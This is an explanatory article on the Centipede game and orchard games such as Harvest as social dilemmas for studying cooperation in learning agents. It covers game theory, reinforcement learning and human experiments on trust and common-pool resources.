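# The Centipede game and the Apple Picking game as tests of cooperation in learning agents

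## What are the two games, and what must a reader know to compare them?

Researchers use the Centipede game and the Apple Picking game to study cooperation. In each game, a player can gain immediately by grabbing, but the players together end up with more if they hold back. The Centipede game began in economics as a puzzle about rational choice. The Apple Picking game comes from machine learning, though it resembles earlier video-game-like experiments with people. Researchers now use both to test learning agents, which are computer programs that start with no knowledge of a game and learn to play it from the rewards they receive.

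In the Centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take or pass as a pot grows. Taking ends the game and gives the mover the larger share, while passing gives the other player the next turn with a bigger pot. A player who passes gets a little less than they would have by taking if the other player takes next, but can get more later if the other player also passes. Robert Rosenthal introduced the game in 1981, and its name comes from a version with a hundred rounds. Experimenters often use far fewer rounds. For example, *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), a study of language models, uses a game with six decision points. Under the standard theory of rational play, the first player takes immediately, although both players would get more if they passed for a while.

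In the Apple Picking game, several agents move around a grid and earn one point for each apple they collect. Apples grow back only while other apples remain nearby, so an area the agents have picked bare stays bare until the game resets. An agent that picks as fast as it can does well for a while, but if every agent does this, the apples soon run out. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put twelve agents into a game of this kind for 1,000 steps at a time. A common-pool resource is a stock that many can draw on, such as a fishery or a grazing pasture, where what one user takes is lost to the others.

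### Social dilemmas and Nash equilibrium

Both games are social dilemmas, situations in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so. The best-known small example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version given in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), the police hold two suspects separately and offer each the same deal. Each serves one year if both stay silent and two years if both testify. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. Testifying is the better choice whatever the other suspect does, so two rational suspects both testify and each serves two years instead of one.

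The table below shows the same structure in points, where more is better. The payoffs come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). Each cell lists the row player's points first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

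A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium here, since a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 point to 0, but mutual cooperation is not, because a player who defects alone rises from 3 points to 4. So an equilibrium can leave every player worse off than if they had all cooperated. A game can also have more than one equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, another standard two-player game, each player gets 4 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the lone cooperator gets 0. Neither player gains by switching alone from mutual cooperation or from mutual defection, so both are equilibria, and the players' difficulty is trusting each other to cooperate.

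Leibo and colleagues use four letters to say exactly when a table like this is a social dilemma. *R* is the reward for mutual cooperation, *P* the punishment for mutual defection, *T* the temptation payoff of a lone defector and *S* the "sucker" payoff of a lone cooperator. The conditions are:

- *R* > *P*, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- *R* > *S*, so that mutual cooperation beats being exploited;
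- 2*R* > *T* + *S*, so that steady cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited;
- *T* > *R*, which they call greed, or *P* > *S*, which they call fear, or both.

Players in the prisoner's dilemma can have two motives to defect, greed and fear, while those in the Stag Hunt have only fear. In the Centipede game, the main motive for taking is fear that the other player will take next. A player who was sure that the other would pass next time would have good reason to pass now. The last turn is the only one where Take gives the higher payoff regardless of what the other player would do.

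### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes it as a loop. The environment is in some state, meaning everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The agent chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The loop then repeats. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been right, so it has to find out by trying.

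An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes, and the agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward. An episode is one run from start to finish, either a single play of the Centipede game or 1,000 steps in the orchard. After each orchard episode, the apples return to their starting positions, but the agents keep what they have learned.

Most agents do not count all rewards equally. They maximise a discounted sum,

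*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …,

where *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and the discount factor *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. Perolat and colleagues set it to 0.99, which sounds patient. But at that setting an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now, and an apple 500 steps away for less than 0.01. The same factor barely touches a six-turn Centipede game, where a payoff at the last turn keeps about 95 per cent of its weight.

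An agent also needs exploration, which means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. A common recipe is to act at random with some probability and otherwise to take the action with the highest estimated value. Perolat and colleagues started that probability at 1, so that their agents wandered blindly at first, and lowered it to 0.1 during training. The estimates themselves came from Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the discounted reward it expects after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step it adjusts the number:

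*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

The bracketed term is the difference between the value the agent expected and the value it now has reason to expect, which is the reward *r* it just received plus the discounted value of the best action *a*′ in the new state *s*′. The learning rate *α* sets how far the estimate moves. When there are too many states to list, a neural network estimates the values.

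### Several learners in one world

The standard model for more than one agent is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and all agents' actions, and a separate reward for each agent. The prisoner's dilemma is a Markov game with a single state.

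The orchard fits this description. Its state includes the position of every agent and apple, and each agent sees only part of it. In the version of Perolat and colleagues, an agent sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and it has eight actions: four steps, two rotations, standing still and firing a beam. The Centipede game needs a small adjustment because its players take turns, whereas in a Markov game all agents act at once. Albrecht and colleagues note that one can translate between the two forms. For Centipede, the state is the number of passes so far, and the waiting player's only action is to wait.

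The simplest way to put learning agents into a Markov game is to have each one learn independently, using only its own reward and treating the other agents as part of the environment. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) traces this approach to Ming Tan's 1993 work on Q-learning. It takes little computation and requires no knowledge of what the others observe or earn. The agents do not reason about one another's learning, which Leibo and colleagues describe as a kind of bounded rationality. Because the other agents are also learning, each agent's environment keeps changing, a problem known as non-stationarity. For example, an agent may find that Pass earns a high reward against a partner that also passes, but that estimate becomes inaccurate once the partner learns to take.

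### From a single choice to a whole policy

A player in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates by choosing "cooperate", but the Apple Picking game has no such action. A step to the left is neither cooperative nor selfish by itself, and we can tell whether an agent is exploiting the others only from what it does over many steps. Leibo and colleagues based the sequential social dilemma on this observation. It is a social dilemma played out over many steps, in which cooperation and defection are properties of policies that the agents have to learn.

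To test whether a Markov game is a sequential social dilemma, a researcher first picks a measurable feature of behaviour and uses it to sort policies into a cooperative set and a defecting set. Policies in between can belong to neither, since cooperativeness usually comes in degrees. The researcher then lets policies from the two sets play one another and records their average long-run returns. The game qualifies if these returns, used in place of *R*, *P*, *S* and *T*, satisfy the inequalities above. The label therefore depends partly on the chosen feature and cut-off. This is a weakness, but it is hard to avoid when the rules don't define cooperation as a move.

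Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) extended this two-player definition to any number of players in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. In their version, each player must earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and more than they would by cooperating while everyone else defects. Defecting must also earn a player more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases. They call the dilemma intertemporal if defecting is also the best policy over a short enough horizon, as stripping the nearest tree is for an agent in the orchard.

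Two games studied by Leibo and colleagues show why a payoff table alone is not enough to predict how learning agents will behave. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can knock each other out with a beam. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if both are close by at the capture. Both games yielded payoff tables of the prisoner's dilemma type, so an analyst with only the tables would treat them alike. But when the researchers gave the agents larger neural networks, the agents defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The researchers attribute this to a difference in which behaviour takes more skill. Aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples in peace, and hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone, so extra capacity favours defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. Two games and quite small networks (two layers of 32 units by default)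 cannot settle how much this difference usually matters, but they show that it can reverse the effect of network size on defection.

The same contrast separates the Centipede game from the Apple Picking game. In a six-turn Centipede game, each player has at most three decisions, which allows eight complete plans, and an agent need only learn to Pass in order to cooperate. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* reasonably treats the game as a sequential social dilemma, since players can cooperate for more or fewer turns. The fit is slightly imperfect because the formal definitions assume symmetrical players, as Du and colleagues point out, and in Centipede one player moves first. In the Apple Picking game, by contrast, an agent must learn to find apples and move towards them, and also to recognise which ones to leave.

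### Harvest, and the games often confused with it

"Apple Picking" is a label for a family of orchard games, not the name of one standard program. The usual members are Harvest and Commons Harvest. Commons Harvest is the version in Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test worlds. Perolat and colleagues called their original "the commons game", and Hughes and colleagues used the name Harvest.

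The versions differ in ways that can affect results. In the original commons game, the beam removes another agent for 25 steps and takes no points directly from anyone. Hughes and colleagues' five-agent Harvest has a fining beam instead. In the version of Harvest used in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), firing the beam takes 1 point from the agent that fires and 50 from the agent it hits. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) describes HarvestPatch, which keeps those penalties but arranges the apples in separate patches, so that one patch can die while the rest survive. *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models* (2023) uses a much smaller Harvest with two players and episodes of 100 steps, which leaves far less time for restraint to benefit the players than the 1,000 steps of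 HarvestPatch.

Two other apple games, Gathering and Cleanup, look much like Harvest on the screen and pose different problems.

| Game | When apples come back | What cooperation consists in |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Only if other apples still stand nearby | Leaving apples unpicked |
| Gathering | Always, after a fixed delay | Not knocking out the rival |
| Cleanup | Only if someone keeps the water clean | Doing the cleaning |

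In Gathering, apples grow back no matter how many the agents pick. A selfish agent attacks its rival, since hitting it twice with the beam leaves the apples to the attacker for a while. Leibo and colleagues' finding that scarcity leads to conflict in Gathering is therefore about fighting over a supply that always renews itself, and it does not carry over to overharvesting without further evidence.

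Cleanup has an orchard fed by a body of water, described as either a river or an aquifer, which slowly fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and stop growing past a certain level. Each episode starts with the waste just past that level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans some of it up, and an agent cannot pick apples while it is cleaning. Hughes and colleagues class Cleanup as a public goods dilemma, in which an individual gives something up to provide a resource that everyone shares. They class Harvest as a commons dilemma, in which an individual is tempted by a benefit that depletes a shared resource, so an agent that does nothing is cooperating in Harvest but free-riding in Cleanup.

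## What does the Centipede game model, and why does theory say to stop at once?

The Centipede game models an exchange that continues only while each side trusts the other to keep it going. For example, two traders with no court to appeal to might split a large deal into small deliveries and take turns. Both gain if they complete the deal, but on their turn, either trader can keep what has arrived and send nothing more. Ken Binmore, the game theorist who named the game, used an example of this kind. He also compared the game to mating in a hermaphroditic sea bass, where two fish take turns providing eggs for the other to fertilise. Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994) gives speculative bubbles as another example. An investor profits from holding on while others do the same, but loses if the others sell first.

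Rosenthal designed the Centipede game to show how counter-intuitive backward induction can be, according to *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Backward induction means solving a game from its last move to its first, assuming a best choice at each point. In the Centipede game, it leads the players to give up almost everything they could have earned.

### A four-move example

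The first experiment on the game, reported in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992), used a version short enough to solve by hand. *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game* (Westveld and Hoff, 2010) gives the payoffs in its reanalysis of the data. The first player, here called Ann, makes the first and third moves, and the second player, Bob, makes the second and fourth.

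| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Bob takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 | $1.00 |
| Ann takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 | $2.00 |
| Bob takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 | $4.00 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 | $8.00 |

The larger share is always four times the smaller one. Each Pass doubles both shares and changes which player would get the larger one. Backward induction starts from the bottom of the table:

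1. At move 4, Bob gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so he takes.
2. At move 3, Ann gets $1.60 by taking. If she passes, Bob will take and leave her $0.80, so she takes.
3. At move 2, Bob gets $0.80 by taking. If he passes, Ann will take and leave him $0.40, so he takes.
4. At move 1, Ann gets $0.40 by taking. If she passes, Bob will take and leave her $0.20, so she takes.

The game therefore ends at once and pays out 50 cents, although $8 was available. Both players would have done better if the game had reached move 3.

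Each step relies on the mover being sure of what comes next, and we can calculate how sure they need to be. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will take at move 2 with probability *p*. If she passes and plans to take at move 3, she expects

0.20*p* + 1.60(1 − *p*),

which is more than $0.40 whenever *p* is below 6/7. The amounts double at every move, so the same threshold applies at moves 2 and 3. A player who cares only about money should therefore pass, at any move but the last, if the other player has more than one chance in seven of passing next. That is not much trust, and this matters later for understanding why people pass.

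### Why every Nash equilibrium ends at the first move

Backward induction yields a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is the best available at every point in the game, even at points that play never reaches. A Nash equilibrium requires less, because its plans can include poor choices at points that play never reaches. Even so, the first player stops at once in every Nash equilibrium of the Centipede game.

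To see why, suppose there were a Nash equilibrium in which the game sometimes went past move 1. Of the endings that occur with positive probability, the latest cannot be the bottom row of the table, because Bob would then be passing at move 4 and could gain $1.60 by taking instead. It must therefore be a Take at some move after the first, and the player at that move must be certain to take, since otherwise the game would sometimes end later. But then the player who moved just before gets half of what they could have had by taking first. They would gain by changing their plan, so the plans were not in equilibrium. The argument also covers players who choose at random between Take and Pass, because it depends only on which endings have positive probability.

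The game still has many Nash equilibria, but Ann takes at move 1 in all of them. They differ only in what the players would have done later. For example, Bob could plan to pass at move 2 up to one time in seven. If he passed more often, Ann would gain by passing at move 1. So the prediction that Ann takes immediately depends on the players being in a Nash equilibrium, but not on subgame perfection.

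### Does rationality require it?

Equilibrium assumes that players predict each other correctly. Whether two rational people would have to reach this equilibrium is a separate question. To take at move 3, Ann has to know that Bob is rational. To take at move 2, Bob has to know that Ann is rational and that she knows he is rational. To take at move 1, Ann has to know that Bob knows both of these things. A hundred-move game needs a chain of about a hundred such steps.

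A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, play must follow backward induction, which means that the first player in the Centipede game takes at once.

Binmore, Philip Reny and others objected to the argument's assumptions about move 2. Bob gets to move only after seeing Ann pass, which she would never do if she satisfied those assumptions. As Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) summarise Reny's version in *Checkmate*, even if both players start with a common belief that everyone maximises their expected payoff, they cannot still hold that belief after a first Pass. Play after that need not follow backward induction, and the Pass itself may be rational.

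For example, in the four-move game, if Ann's surprising Pass convinces Bob that there is more than a one-in-seven chance of her passing again, he should pass too. If Ann can foresee this, she should pass at move 1. The definition of rationality doesn't require Bob to treat her Pass as a slip that she won't repeat.

This does not refute Aumann's theorem, which assumes that players would choose rationally at every decision point, including those they know play will not reach. The conclusion follows from that assumption. The objection is that the assumption is a strange basis for deciding what to do after a Pass. The theorem describes two players who would never doubt each other's rationality, whatever they saw, so it gives little guidance to someone who has just watched the other player pass, as most second players have in practice. Aumann also acknowledged that the result is unintuitive. Levitt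 and colleagues quote him as saying that most people would respond, "if this is rationality, they want none of it."

### How people play

McKelvey and Palfrey chose the game because they expected Nash equilibrium to predict play poorly, and it did. They ran three sessions of the four-move version, two with students from Pasadena (20 and 18 people) and one with 20 students from the California Institute of Technology. Each person kept the same role and played nine or ten games, each against a new, anonymous opponent. The experimenters read the rules aloud, ran a practice session, gave a quiz and paid winnings in cash. Confusion about the rules is therefore unlikely to explain the results, and so is the hope of being repaid by the same person in a later game.

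The table below shows where the games ended, with a six-move version for comparison. There were 281 games of each length. The percentages come from the counts that McKelvey and Palfrey (2015) gave in *Erratum to: Quantal response equilibria for extensive form games*. (The erratum prints a Take rate of 0.527 for the fifth move of the longer game, but its own counts imply 0.73, which is the figure used here.)

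| Game ended by | Four-move game | Six-move game |
|---|---|---|
| Take at move 1 | 7% | 1% |
| Take at move 2 | 36% | 6% |
| Take at move 3 | 37% | 20% |
| Take at move 4 | 15% | 38% |
| Take at move 5 | – | 25% |
| Take at move 6 | – | 8% |
| Nobody taking | 5% | 1% |

Only 7 per cent of the four-move games ended at move 1, where theory predicts that all of them should end. Players became more likely to take as the game went on. Of those who reached each later move, 38 per cent took at move 2, 64 per cent at move 3 and 75 per cent at move 4. All these rates are below 6/7, or about 86 per cent, so passing was more profitable than taking at every move except the last. A first player who passed and then took at move 3 could expect about $1.06, compared with 40 cents for taking immediately.

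Individuals varied a great deal. Across all the sessions, including the six-move games and some with higher stakes, Engineering & Science reports that one of 138 people took at every opportunity, while nine passed at every opportunity. People also took earlier with practice. Westveld and Hoff number the possible endings from 1 to 5 and find that the average ending came about 0.067 earlier with each additional game. Across ten games this adds up to a little over half a move, which still leaves people a long way from taking at move 1. When they shuffled the order of the games a thousand times, no shuffle produced as strong a drift, so the drift is very unlikely to be due to chance. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated the design and found a somewhat faster drift towards early taking.

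### Two studies of chess players

Students may be bad at reasoning backwards from the end of a game. Chess players practise this for years, and two groups of researchers had them play a six-move Centipede game. The stakes were much larger than in the student experiments. On the first move, the first player could take $4 and leave the second player $1. If nobody took, the first player received $256 and the second $64.

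Two field experiments with chess players produced very different results. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, found that 69 per cent of players stopped at the first move, including all 26 Grandmasters (the highest title in chess) who had the chance. Levitt and colleagues followed the same design as closely as they could with 206 players at two American tournaments. Only 3.9 per cent of first players stopped at once, and none of the 16 Grandmasters did. About 45 per cent of the games reached the fifth move.

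Palacios-Huerta and Volij attribute their result to what chess players believe about one another. On this view, experts reason backwards by habit and expect other experts to do the same, so neither player expects the other to return a Pass. Their laboratory experiment supports the idea that beliefs matter. When students played against chess players, the outcomes moved towards the equilibrium, and chess players stopped at the first move less often when they faced students. We would expect both results if people take early mainly because they think the other player will.

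A further test by Levitt and colleagues weakens the link between skill and stopping. Their chess players also played Race to 100, in which two people take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. Kindness and trust have no role here, because one player wins everything. In 57 per cent of the pairs, a player found this solution at the earliest opportunity. A second version, with numbers from 1 to 10, was much harder.

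Fifteen people played both versions of the race perfectly. In the Centipede game, they had ten chances to stop at the first move and never did, and they stopped at only 17 per cent of their opportunities over the whole game. People who had shown no skill in the race passed about as often. The group is small, but the result makes it hard to argue that people pass because they can't work out the backward induction. Levitt and colleagues conclude that the Centipede game is a poor test of whether someone can reason backwards.

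This leaves the disagreement between the two studies unexplained. Levitt and colleagues suggest that their players brought cooperative habits from tournament chess, where players sometimes agree on a draw or on how to split the prize money. One Grandmaster said of his unseen opponent, "this man is my friend. I can trust him." But tournament players in the earlier study presumably knew the same customs. One possible difference is how sure the players were about whom they faced. In the earlier study they knew that the opponent was another chess player, while in the later one they could only infer it from the setting. Neither study tests the effect of this difference on its own. The safest reading is that expertise does not determine how someone plays, and that the same kind of person may stop at once or continue depending on what they expect.

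### Why do people pass?

The simplest explanation is that people care about the other player, and a moderate amount of concern is enough. Suppose Bob values each dollar Ann gets as much as *w* dollars of his own. By passing at move 4, he gives up $1.60 and Ann gains $5.60, so he passes if *w* is above 2/7, or about 0.29. The payoffs keep the same proportions throughout the game, so a player with *w* above 2/7 would also pass at every earlier move, even if the other player were certain to take next.

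The last move gives the best evidence that some players care about the other player's payoff, because a Pass there cannot be an attempt to earn more later. In the four-move game, a quarter of the people who reached the last move passed. In the study by Levitt and colleagues, 37 per cent did so, at a cost of $64 each. Some of them may have been rewarding a partner's earlier generosity, which differs from general kindness but is still a concern for someone else's payoff.

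Concern for others can't be the whole explanation, though. McKelvey and Palfrey tested it with Mark Fey in a version where the total never grows. The two shares start equal, and each Pass moves a quarter of the smaller share into the larger one. Passing only makes the split less fair, so both selfish and kind players should take at once. Yet Engineering & Science reports that more than half of these games went past the first move. They ended sooner than games with a growing total, and the rate of taking rose steeply after the first move, so the growing total matters too.

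#### Doubt about the other player

In McKelvey and Palfrey's original explanation of why players pass, only a few people need to be kind and always pass. Selfish players who think their opponent might be one of them then have a reason to pass for a while too.

Suppose that in the four-move game 5 in every 100 players always pass, while the rest care only about money. If only those five Bobs passed at move 2, Ann would know that she was facing one of them and would pass at move 3. But then selfish Bobs would also want to pass at move 2, in order to take $3.20 at move 4. In equilibrium, 30 of the 95 selfish Bobs do so. Ann is then indifferent between taking and passing at move 3, because five of the 35 Bobs who passed at move 2, or one in seven, will pass again. At move 1, a selfish Ann does better by passing if the chance that Bob will pass at move 2 is more than one in seven. That chance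 is 35 per cent, so she passes. By the same calculation, about 2 per cent of unconditional passers is enough to make her pass.

So a small doubt about the other player's character can overturn the prediction that players stop at once. The model also correctly implies that people take more often later in the game, but it is less accurate about the rates. If 5 per cent of players always pass, it predicts that nobody takes at move 1, 65 per cent take at move 2, and 86 per cent take at each of the last two moves. The observed rates at moves 2 to 4 were 38, 64 and 75 per cent. Assuming that 9 per cent always pass would correct the figure for move 2 but leave the last two unchanged. The model also cannot explain passing in games with a constant total, where a kind player has no reason to pass.

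Another check is to change the final payoff so that both players get nothing if nobody takes. The backward induction would be the same, since Bob would still take at move 4. But passing there would now hurt both players, so even a kind Bob would take. Ann could then get at most $0.80 by passing at move 3, and selfish Bobs would have nobody to imitate. Psychologists compared games with positive and zero final payoffs and found that people cooperated less when the final payoff was zero. Standard equilibrium theory treats the two games as equivalent, so it can't explain the difference, but a theory based on hope about the other player can.

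#### Limited depth of reasoning

People may also pass because they think the other player reasons only a few steps ahead. Some models represent this by sorting players into levels. In the simplest version, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. Passing is very profitable against someone who flips a coin at each move, so a level-1 Ann never takes and a level-1 Bob takes only at move 4. A level-2 Ann expects Bob to take at move 4, so she takes at move 3. A level-3 Bob expects that and takes at move 2, and a level-4 Ann expects that and takes at move 1.

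A player's level reflects both what the player can work out and what the player expects of others. The theory can therefore still fit the Race to 100 results, because a perfect reasoner who doubts the opponent's reasoning will also pass. It cannot explain passing at the last move, where any player above level 0 takes.

To test the theory, Hu and colleagues had 192 people at two Californian universities play six different six-move Centipede games in three ways. In the first, players moved in turn as usual. In the second, each player chose one of four plans in advance: take at their first, second or third turn, or never take. In the third, each player marked Take or Pass in advance for all three turns, including turns that their own earlier Take would prevent. These are the same game under standard theory, but not under a theory with level-0 players, who choose at random. Such a player takes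 at the first turn half the time when choosing between Take and Pass, but only a quarter of the time when choosing among four plans. More sophisticated players, who allow for this, should therefore also wait longer when choosing among plans.

The games did end later with the four plans, at stage 4.00 on average, compared with 3.86 for each of the other two methods, counting a game without a Take as ending at stage 7. The difference is statistically significant but small, about a seventh of a move. Everyone played the turn-by-turn version last, which might have affected comparisons with it, but the researchers varied the order of the two planning methods and found the same gap between them. Hu and colleagues had picked three games where the theory predicted a large effect and three where it predicted a small one, but the effect was no larger in the first group. The theory fit the results better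 when they also allowed for player errors.

#### Error

McKelvey and Palfrey eventually built a theory around error itself, called quantal response equilibrium. In this theory, players choose better options more often than worse ones but not always, and everyone takes the others' mistakes into account. The probability of taking at a given move is

1 / (1 + e^(−*λD*)),

where *D* is the expected gain from taking instead of passing, and *λ* measures precision. When *λ* is 0, players choose at random. As *λ* grows, mistakes disappear and the model approaches the standard prediction that Ann takes at once. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, so players seldom pass at the last move, where the gain from taking is certain. But because they sometimes do, passing at move 3 is less foolish than it would otherwise be, and the effect grows as we work back towards move 1.

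McKelvey and Palfrey estimated *λ* at 1.70 for the four-move game, with payoffs in dollars. They also fitted a second version in which about 4 per cent of players always pass.

| | Observed Take rate | Error only | Error and some who always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | 7% | 25% | 9% |
| Move 2 | 38% | 32% | 31% |
| Move 3 | 64% | 68% | 78% |
| Move 4 | 75% | 94% | 94% |

A model that explains passing only by players' errors fits the middle of the game well with one adjustable number. It can also produce passing when the total payoff is constant, which is why Palfrey argued in 1994 that there was no need to assume any altruists. But it predicts more than three times as much taking on the first move as occurred in the experiment. Adding a few players who always pass corrects this and improves the overall fit, though it makes the prediction for move 3 worse.

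Westveld and Hoff extended the theory by letting precision change with each game a person plays. Their model fits the data better than the earlier versions and explains the drift towards early taking, since players who make fewer mistakes give their opponents less reason to pass. They also found that games involving the same person tended to end similarly, so a model that treats everyone as equally prone to error leaves out a difference between people.

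The largest remaining gap between prediction and data is at move 4. Both versions predict that about 6 per cent of players pass there, but 14 of the 57 players who reached it did (about 25 per cent). This is hard to explain unless players were more generous than the models allow, or wanted to repay a partner who had already passed twice.

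## What does the Apple Picking game model, and where is the dilemma?

The Apple Picking game models a common-pool resource that renews itself and is hard to fence off, such as a fishery, a pasture or a groundwater basin. Economists divide such a resource into a stock and a flow. In a fishery, the stock is the fish in the sea and the flow is the new fish they produce. A fleet that catches only the flow can continue indefinitely, but one that cuts into the stock will have less to catch later. In the game, the standing apples are the stock and the apples that grow back are the flow. The game resembles fisheries and pastures more closely than groundwater, because the growth of fish and grass depends on how much people have left, while rain refills an aquifer even when little water remains in it.

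In his 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the standard account of how such resources fail. He imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps everything it earns, but all the herders share the damage from the extra grazing. Each herder therefore has a reason to keep adding animals, and eventually the pasture is ruined. No herder can prevent this by holding back alone, since the others will use the grass.

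The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected evidence that this outcome is not inevitable. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) and later work, she described communities that had managed their own fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. People in these communities bargain, agree on rules and take disputes to local officials. Some divide the resource instead. Perolat and colleagues give the example of fisheries, including the lobster industry in Maine, where fishers keep to territories. Hardin's argument describes the incentives well, but people can respond to them in different ways.

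### The experiments with people

Most laboratory experiments on shared resources asked each participant to decide only how much to take. This made the theoretical prediction clear but left out where the resource is and how it recovers. Marco Janssen, Ostrom and others therefore built an experiment that resembles a video game. Each participant moves a figure around a screen in real time, collects units of a resource that grows back, and earns a fixed amount of money for each unit.

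In the 2010 version by Janssen and colleagues, participants could also pay a fee to fine someone else. In a 2008 version, Janssen and Ostrom found that participants often cooperated by splitting the resource into separate territories, much as some fishers do.

These participants had a lifetime of experience with sharing and fairness. Perolat and colleagues wanted to know what trial and error could achieve without it, so they built a similar environment and replaced the people with learning agents. They also replaced the fine with a beam that temporarily removes its target from the game. They considered the beam more realistic because it affects what happens in the orchard, while a fine only changes a score. The target misses the chance to pick apples, and the attacker loses a little picking time by chasing and aiming.

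### The rules

In the main version, twelve agents share a large open map for 1,000 steps, with the limited view and eight actions described earlier. An agent picks an apple by moving onto its square. The beam is five squares wide, and any agent it hits misses 25 steps. Each agent sees itself as blue and all the others as red, so it cannot tell by colour which of them stripped a patch earlier. This makes it hard to reward or punish a particular agent for its behaviour.

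Whether an apple grows back depends on how many others stand within two squares of the empty spot.

| Apples standing nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if the number stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

Commons Harvest uses the same idea, but its apples regrow more slowly. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), the chance that an apple regrows on each step is 0.1 per cent with one apple nearby, 0.5 per cent with two and 2.5 per cent with three or more.

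A small example shows how much more the agents can harvest with these numbers if they hold back. Suppose five apple trees form a cross, with one in the middle and one on each side, so all five are within two squares of one another. The agents always leave a fixed number of apples unpicked and pick any new one as soon as it appears. The table gives the average harvest per 100 steps.

| Apples always left standing | Harvest in the original game | Harvest in Commons Harvest |
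|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy in both games is to leave three apples. Leaving four wastes growing space, and leaving fewer than three slows regrowth sharply. An agent can therefore do serious damage well before it takes the last apple. In Commons Harvest, a group that always picks down to one apple gets less than a tenth of what it could have had, even though the patch never dies.

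### The last apple in a patch

The conflict between private and collective interest is clearest when a patch has one apple left. Suppose an agent is next to it. Eating the apple earns 1 point and kills the patch. Let *V* be the number of apples the group could expect to pick from the patch later if everyone left this one for now. If the agents discount future rewards, later apples count for less in *V*. If *N* agents shared the harvest equally, each would get *V*/*N*.

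The group does better by leaving the apple if *V* is greater than 1. But the agent does better by eating it if 1 is greater than *V*/*N*, which means that *V* is less than *N*. Eating the apple is therefore privately tempting and collectively wasteful when

1 < *V* < *N*.

With seven agents, this happens whenever *V* is between 1 and 7. If *V* is 4, for example, the agent gets 1 point by eating the apple and about 0.57 by leaving it, so it gains about 0.43 by eating. The other six agents lose about 0.57 each, or about 3.43 in total, so the group is 3 points worse off.

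This is Hardin's argument applied to a single apple. The eater receives the whole benefit but bears only one-seventh of the loss. The problem disappears when an agent is alone, because it then bears the whole loss, and no value of *V* satisfies the condition when *N* equals 1. A single agent trained by Perolat and colleagues did learn a nearly optimal way to harvest a small orchard.

For the cross of five trees, we estimate *V* when one apple remains and plenty of time is left, using the original regrowth rule and a discount factor of 0.99. If the agents let the patch recover to three apples and then pick only the surplus, *V* is about 5.9. Seven agents would get about 0.84 each, so any one of them does better by eating the last apple. Twelve agents would get 0.49 each, which makes the temptation stronger. But five agents would get 1.18 each, so each would gain by leaving the apple if the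 others left it too.

The same calculation for Commons Harvest gives a *V* of about 0.84, which is less than the 1 point available now, so even a sole owner with that discount factor should eat the apple. An agent might therefore destroy a patch because it gives too little weight to the future, with no conflict of interest involved. A researcher who sees an empty orchard can distinguish this from a conflict of interest by checking what the same agent does alone. Commons Harvest may still pose a dilemma, because larger patches can regrow from more places at once, which raises *V*.

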